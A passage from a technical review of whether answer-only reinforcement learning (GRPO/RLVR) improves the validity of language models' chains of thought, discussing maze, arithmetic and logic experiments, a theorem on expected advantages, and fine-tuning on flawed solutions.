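| Caves, 140 | 89.1 | 43.4 | 38.7 |

GRPO increased the number of mazes that the corridor model solved validly. The same number rose at first for the cave model, but by the end of training that model found far more correct paths than before training and solved fewer mazes with a valid log. This is the most direct evidence that answer-only rewards can make reasoning worse while making answers better. The decline came with longer training, as did the decline in coverage in Yue and colleagues' runs.

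Valmeekam and colleagues also trained models on mazes paired with logs from other mazes. GRPO raised the corridor version's accuracy from 83.3% to 99.5%, though none of its logs were valid at any stage. Models trained on paths alone did much worse, so the logs evidently helped even though they didn't record a search of the maze being solved. In Puduppully and colleagues' arithmetic, by contrast, a model trained on mismatched chains did well on short problems but was no more accurate than always guessing zero on problems with 20 or more operations. The content of the chain seems to matter more when a problem needs many steps in sequence.

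### Where the measures agree and conflict

Results are mixed on whether GRPO improves validity, which is what CoT-Pass@k counts. Zhang and colleagues found more validly solved problems after GRPO. Valmeekam and colleagues found the same for corridors but not for caves. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) see little reason to expect validity to improve under a reward that ignores the chain of thought. Given Zhang and colleagues' results, that is too pessimistic as a general rule.

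The tasks may explain part of the conflict. In a long arithmetic problem, a wrong step usually spoils the answer, so rewarding the answer also favours correct steps. A maze path can be checked against the maze whatever log comes before it, so rewarding the path does much less to favour a valid log. Yu and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since reasoning chains got worse where the model could answer without them and improved on hard mathematics. The tasks can't be the whole explanation, because the corridor model's logs stayed valid under the same kind of reward.

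A fall in causal importance doesn't contradict Wen and colleagues, because CoT-Pass@k doesn't test faithfulness. A fall in sufficiency comes closer to contradicting them, because a vague chain usually leaves out steps that a valid one needs. But the sufficiency test hides the question from the judge, so a chain that says "add the two numbers given" would fail even if the problem required nothing more.

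Coherence points in RLVR's favour, but the evidence comes from one small model and an unreliable judge.

### What small models and artificial tasks leave open

Most of these models have between 100 million and 3 billion parameters, while Wen and colleagues' main result comes from a pair of 32-billion-parameter models. Size could reverse the effect. When Yu and colleagues repeated their experiment with a 7B model, sufficiency generally improved over training, whereas the 1.5B model ended with low scores on most tasks.

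The models trained from scratch also differ from ordinary base models in their training data, which covers one kind of problem and one way of writing a solution. Web text contains many methods for the same problem, some sound and some not, and RLVR may work largely by changing which of them a pretrained model uses. An experiment can't show this if its base model has learned only one method. For the same reason, a checker that accepts only one method works well on the models trained from scratch but would reject many good solutions from a larger model.

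Only Zhang and colleagues compared base and tuned models at large k with a program checking the steps, and they stopped at k = 128. Their generator could produce new problems for testing an ordinary pretrained model such as Qwen2.5-32B, with 1,024 samples per problem before and after RLVR. The checker would have to accept more than one correct solution to each problem. This is feasible for arithmetic because a program can recompute every quantity the model defines. The test would use the same base model as the AIME comparison and would not depend on a model judge.

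## Why rewarding answers might improve reasoning

RLVR rewards only the final answer, so it isn't obvious why it should improve the reasoning that leads to it. Wen and colleagues argue that if sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does, rewarding right answers favours sound reasoning on average. They formalise this as a theorem about GRPO.

### How GRPO scores a solution

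GRPO weights each solution by its advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If k of N solutions have the right answer, each correct solution has an advantage of √((N − k)/k) and each incorrect one has −√(k/(N − k)). With two right answers out of eight, the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58. With one out of eight, they are +2.65 and −0.38, so a correct solution gets more weight when fewer solutions in its group are correct.

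Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, set out how training uses these advantages. Let r be a token's new probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. GRPO maximises the average over tokens of

min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where A is the advantage and clip keeps r between the two limits. If ε is 0.2 and A is positive, raising a token's probability from 0.10 to 0.12 improves the objective, but raising it further adds nothing. This keeps each update small.

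All the tokens in a solution share one advantage, so a false step in a solution with the right answer gets the same boost as a sound one. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) tests how often this matters by having two 30B models restart their solutions to DAPO's training problems 90% of the way through the reasoning. The paper reports that some restarts from correct solutions went wrong, which suggests that the original answer was partly a guess, but many incorrect solutions had been on the way to the right answer.

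Rewarding a lucky solution also reduces the credit given to a sound one in the same group, as *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (2025) points out. If one of eight solutions is sound, one is lucky and six are wrong, the sound and lucky solutions each get an advantage of +1.73. If the lucky one had earned no reward, its advantage would have been −0.38 and the sound one's would have been +2.65.

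### The theorem

Let p be the share of a model's chains on one problem that are valid, α the chance that a valid chain gives the right answer, and β that chance for an invalid chain. In a large group, the mean reward is

μ = pα + (1 − p)β

and the standard deviation σ is √(μ(1 − μ)), because every reward is 0 or 1. A valid chain earns α on average, so its expected advantage is (α − μ)/σ. Substituting for μ gives

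valid chains: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

invalid chains: −p(α − β)/σ

If valid chains of thought are more likely than invalid ones to reach the correct answer (α > β), valid chains have a positive expected advantage and invalid chains a negative one. Wen and colleagues conclude that GRPO steadily increases p, the probability that the model produces a valid chain. They assume that α > β because pretraining has already given the model enough knowledge and logic for sound reasoning to make a correct answer more likely.

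| p | α | β | Mean reward | Expected advantage, valid | Expected advantage, invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.26 | +1.46 | −0.36 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.82 | +0.21 | −0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.56 | −0.32 | +0.08 |

Training pushes the model strongly towards valid reasoning when invalid chains rarely reach the correct answer. Raising β, the probability that they do, from 0.1 to 0.8 makes this push seven times weaker. If β exceeds α, the same probability for valid chains, training favours invalid chains instead. That could happen if a problem's official answer is wrong, or if valid chains are so long that they often hit the token limit before reaching an answer.

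Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail. A model may have learned something false in pretraining that happens to produce right answers, and GRPO would then reinforce it. They suspect that something like this explains the poor readability and mixed languages of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with RLVR directly from a pretrained model.

### How much the theorem explains

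Whether α exceeds β depends on what counts as a valid chain. Wen and colleagues' preprint requires a chain to be logically accurate and complete, and the ICLR version also requires its logic to lead to the true answer. A model that has written such a chain only has to copy out the result, so α is close to 1 by definition and almost certain to exceed β. This makes the theorem easier to defend but less informative, because the main open question is then how often invalid chains reach the correct answer (β).

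The derivation also works for any property that is more common among solutions with right answers, not only for correct logic. The preprint applies it to length. If long chains are right more often than short ones, GRPO favours long chains, which would explain why R1-Zero's responses grew during training.

The theorem compares averages, so its conditions can all hold even when training reinforces a particular invalid method more strongly than valid reasoning. Suppose α is 0.9, β is 0.1, and 5% of all chains use an invalid shortcut, such as checking a pattern for a few values, that gives the right answer 95% of the time. The other invalid chains give the right answer about 4% of the time, which keeps β at 0.1. The shortcut's expected advantage is then +1.57, compared with +1.46 for valid chains.

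The theorem also doesn't establish that right answers become better reasoned. In the same case, 18% of solutions are valid and right, and 8% are invalid and right. Both kinds earn the same reward, so if training multiplies each solution's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, both grow at the same rate. Once the wrong answers are gone, the share of valid chains has risen from 20% to 69%, as the theorem predicts. But P(CC|CA), the share of right answers with a valid chain, was 69% all along. A rise in P(CC|CA) on a problem therefore needs another explanation, perhaps that valid methods learned on one problem also help on others.

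Even a rise in p isn't guaranteed. In a toy model, each possible solution has one adjustable score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The model has 100 valid solutions with the right answer, each with a probability of 0.2%. One invalid solution, also with the right answer, has a probability of 30%, and 1,000 wrong solutions share the remaining 50% equally. Here α is 1 and β is 0.375, so the theorem applies. But a gradient step changes each score in proportion to that solution's current probability, so most of the gain goes to the common invalid solution, and the total probability of the valid ones falls.

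Real networks don't store a separate score for each solution, so this won't necessarily happen in practice. But it resembles the preference for already likely proofs that He and colleagues found in Lean, although they caution that GRPO may behave differently in models that write long reasoning.

### New problems and coverage

The theorem applies to one training problem at a time. Wen and colleagues state that it gives no guarantee for new problems. It also gives no guarantee for coverage. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), a separate analysis of GRPO, has a similar limit. It proves that, under mild assumptions, the success rate on a prompt converges to a value above the reference model's, but success means a correct answer, regardless of the reasoning.

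As with ordinary pass@k, the average rate of valid, correct solutions can rise while coverage falls. If training raises that rate from 0.3 to 0.9 on one problem and lowers it from 0.01 to 0 on another, the average rises from 0.155 to 0.45, but CoT-Pass@1,024 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't account for updates from other problems, and Zhou attributes such losses to those updates. At DAPO's group size of 16, 85% of the second problem's groups would contain no valid solution to reinforce.

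### What happened during training

Wen and colleagues repeated DAPO's training of Qwen2.5-32B to see when the reasoning improved. The run took more than two weeks on 32 GPUs and reached a pass@1 of about 44% on AIME 2024, below the 50% that DAPO's developers had reported. The original 8B judge assessed the chains of thought.

P(CC|CA) on the training problems and CoT-Pass@1 on AIME 2024 both began to rise within the first 20 steps. The gain on AIME matters more because the theorem doesn't predict it. Wen and colleagues also tested checkpoints from steps 30, 60 and 210 with up to 1,024 samples per problem, and report that CoT-Pass@k improved from the start.

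Each training step includes 16 gradient updates, so 20 steps are 320 updates, which is still very early for a model to have learned new mathematics. A simpler explanation is that the model quickly shifted towards a careful way of writing solutions that it already had, which would also satisfy a judge that penalises missing steps. The early gain is real on the stricter count, but it fits the view that RLVR brings out existing abilities at least as well as the view that it creates new ones.

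Answers improved faster than reasoning. After about 180 steps, the model got most of the easier training problems right nearly every time. After 400 steps, the median P(CC|CA) on problems it almost always answered correctly was still only about 0.7. On a typical such problem, the judge rejected the reasoning in about three in ten solutions with correct answers.

GRPO can do little about those solutions because all the advantages are zero when every answer in a group is right. DAPO drops such groups from training. Wen and colleagues recognise this as a limit of rewarding answers alone.

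The same figures conflict with part of their explanation. They expect β to fall during training as the model relies less on false beliefs and chance, which would widen the gap between α and β. But if a model gets a problem right 99% of the time and only 70% of its chains are valid, the invalid chains must be right at least 96% of the time. On these problems, β has risen almost to 1 and the gap has nearly closed. The judge may have wrongly rejected some valid chains, which would lower the true share of invalid ones, but any that remain still nearly always reach the right answer.

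When Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO's problems, accuracy rose steadily, but the share of right answers with flawed reasoning stayed at about 30%, as judged by Qwen3-32B. This would be expected if training increased sound and lucky solutions in the same proportion. The finding may conflict less than it seems to with the Qwen2.5-32B result, because a model with extra mathematical pretraining could have started near the level that Qwen2.5-32B reached only after training. However, the levels are hard to compare because the two studies used different judges.

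In another experiment, Ding and colleagues trained a model while treating solutions with right answers but flawed reasoning as wrong. The model improved more slowly on AIME 2024 at first but ended up well ahead of the one trained in the usual way. They infer that such flawed solutions help early on, when the model has few sound ones to learn from, but hinder learning later.

The gap between answers and reasoning was much larger on logic problems. Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediates*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions whose answer is either true or false:

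| Hard logic problems (%) | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 46.0 | 91.3 |
| Right answer and sound chain | 9.0 | 22.0 |
| Sound chains among right answers | 20 | 24 |

The model more than doubled its rate of soundly reasoned answers, so the theorem's prediction holds. But the share of right answers that had sound reasoning hardly changed. If every sound chain led to the right answer, unsound chains were right 41% of the time before training and 89% after. The model evidently learned to find the answer in some way that its written steps don't justify. The exact levels are uncertain because gpt-oss-120b judged soundness here too.

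### Rewards that lead nowhere

P(CC|CA) rises in some runs, possibly because sound methods carry over from one problem to another and lucky ones don't. Chen, He and Zhao (2026) offer some evidence for this in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*. They looked at training problems that a model initially solved less than 10% of the time. The model improved on some of these under GRPO, but it still solved others less than 10% of the time at the end, even though it had earned rewards on them during training.

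| Share of the hard training problems (%) | Improved | Rewarded but not improved | Never rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.6 | 30.2 | 23.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 31.6 | 21.9 | 37.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.2 | 16.7 | 47.2 |

The rows don't add up to 100 because a problem counted as improved or not improved only if it had the same result in three separate runs.

A shortage of right answers doesn't explain the gap. Chen, He and Zhao made sure each group of eight answers to a problem included exactly one right one, reusing earlier right answers where necessary, and the gap remained. It also remained when they used groups of 64 or first trained the model on correct solutions from elsewhere.

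They then compared how training on correct answers to different problems would change the network. For easy problems, these changes were very similar, so progress on one should help with the others. For the problems that never improved, the changes were not similar to each other or to those for other problems. GPT-5-mini also scored the reasoning behind correct answers lower on these problems, and the difference grew during training.

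One of the problems is to find the volume of the region where |x + y + z| + |x + y − z| ≤ 8 and no coordinate is negative. The answer is 32, because the condition limits x + y and z to at most 4 each. The model treats the region as a flat square, gives it corners with negative coordinates, computes an area of 256, and divides by 8 to get 32. Rewarding this solution teaches the model nothing it could use on other problems.

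These are small models, and the link between poor reasoning and lack of progress is a correlation. Still, it suggests that answer-only rewards can work despite many false positive solutions because sound solutions push the network in a common direction, while lucky ones push it in scattered directions. A shortcut that works on many problems would also push it in a common direction, which may be what happened with the true-or-false questions.

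### Teaching a fresh model

To supplement the judge's verdicts on the chains, Wen and colleagues fine-tuned fresh copies of Qwen2.5-32B on solutions to DAPO's training problems. The solutions came from the base model, from steps 0–20 and 180–200 of the repeated run, and from the finished DAPO-Qwen-32B. If a later stage of training produces better chains, a model fine-tuned on them should do better on new problems.

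Pass@1 on AIME 2024 and 2025, averaged over 32 samples per problem, was higher when the chains came from a later stage. Without reinforcement learning, the copy trained on DAPO-Qwen-32B's chains roughly matched that model's pass@1.

For each stage, Wen and colleagues also trained separate copies of the model on the chains that the judge had approved and on those it had rejected. Even among the rejected chains, training on later ones generally worked better than training on earlier ones. They infer that the overall quality of flawed chains improves during training, despite some wrong steps. That is plausible, since a long solution with one mistake can still show a good method. Errors in the judge's labels could also be part of the explanation. The judge sometimes rejects sound chains, and Taşaltı and colleagues found that it misses small errors, so each set probably contained some chains that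 belonged in the other.

However, a chain doesn't have to be valid to be useful for training. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) sampled 48,000 solutions to 3,000 of DAPO's problems from a 4B Qwen3 model. They fine-tuned some models on the 22,222 solutions with right answers and others on the 25,778 with wrong ones. On mathematics benchmarks, the models trained on wrong answers were 97.7% as accurate as those trained on right ones. Qwen3-4B-Base even improved from 13.1% to 34.6% on the problems for which it had been trained only on wrong solutions. Yu and colleagues conclude that such training mainly teaches a model to work step by step, using knowledge it already has.

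Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, suggest two reasons why models can learn from wrong solutions. Many of the steps in these solutions are valid, and model-written text is easier for another model to learn from than human solutions because it is closer to what that model would write. Correctness still mattered a good deal on Countdown, one of their tests, where models trained on correct solutions scored 34–38% and those trained on wrong ones scored 16–21%.

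*Hint Tuning* (2026) reports that a model scored 50.0% on AIME 2025 after training on 1,000 unfiltered chains and 43.3% after training on only the 421 with correct answers. Filtering for correctness may not explain the whole gap, because the unfiltered set also had more than twice as many examples and kept more of the long attempts at hard problems. In a more extreme case, models that Puduppully and colleagues trained on mismatched chains answered 82% of familiar problems correctly without ever writing a valid chain.

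The fine-tuning test therefore shows that RLVR changed the chains in a way that helps other models, but it can't show that the chains became more valid. Training on later chains might work better because they are longer, check their results more often or cover harder problems, since the base model's usable chains came only from problems it could already answer. Yu and colleagues found that training on 500 problems with many solutions each worked as well as training on 16,000 with a few each, so the number of problems is an unlikely explanation, but their difficulty could still matter.

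In Wen and colleagues' curves for larger k, the copy trained on DAPO-Qwen-32B's chains came close to that model on both pass@k and CoT-Pass@k, so whatever it learned also led to chains that the judge approved. Wen and colleagues report that the copy trained on the base model's own correct answers began to guess less, and they compare this to one round of RLVR. Training a model on its own correct answers, without solutions from a stronger model, was enough to produce some of the improvement.
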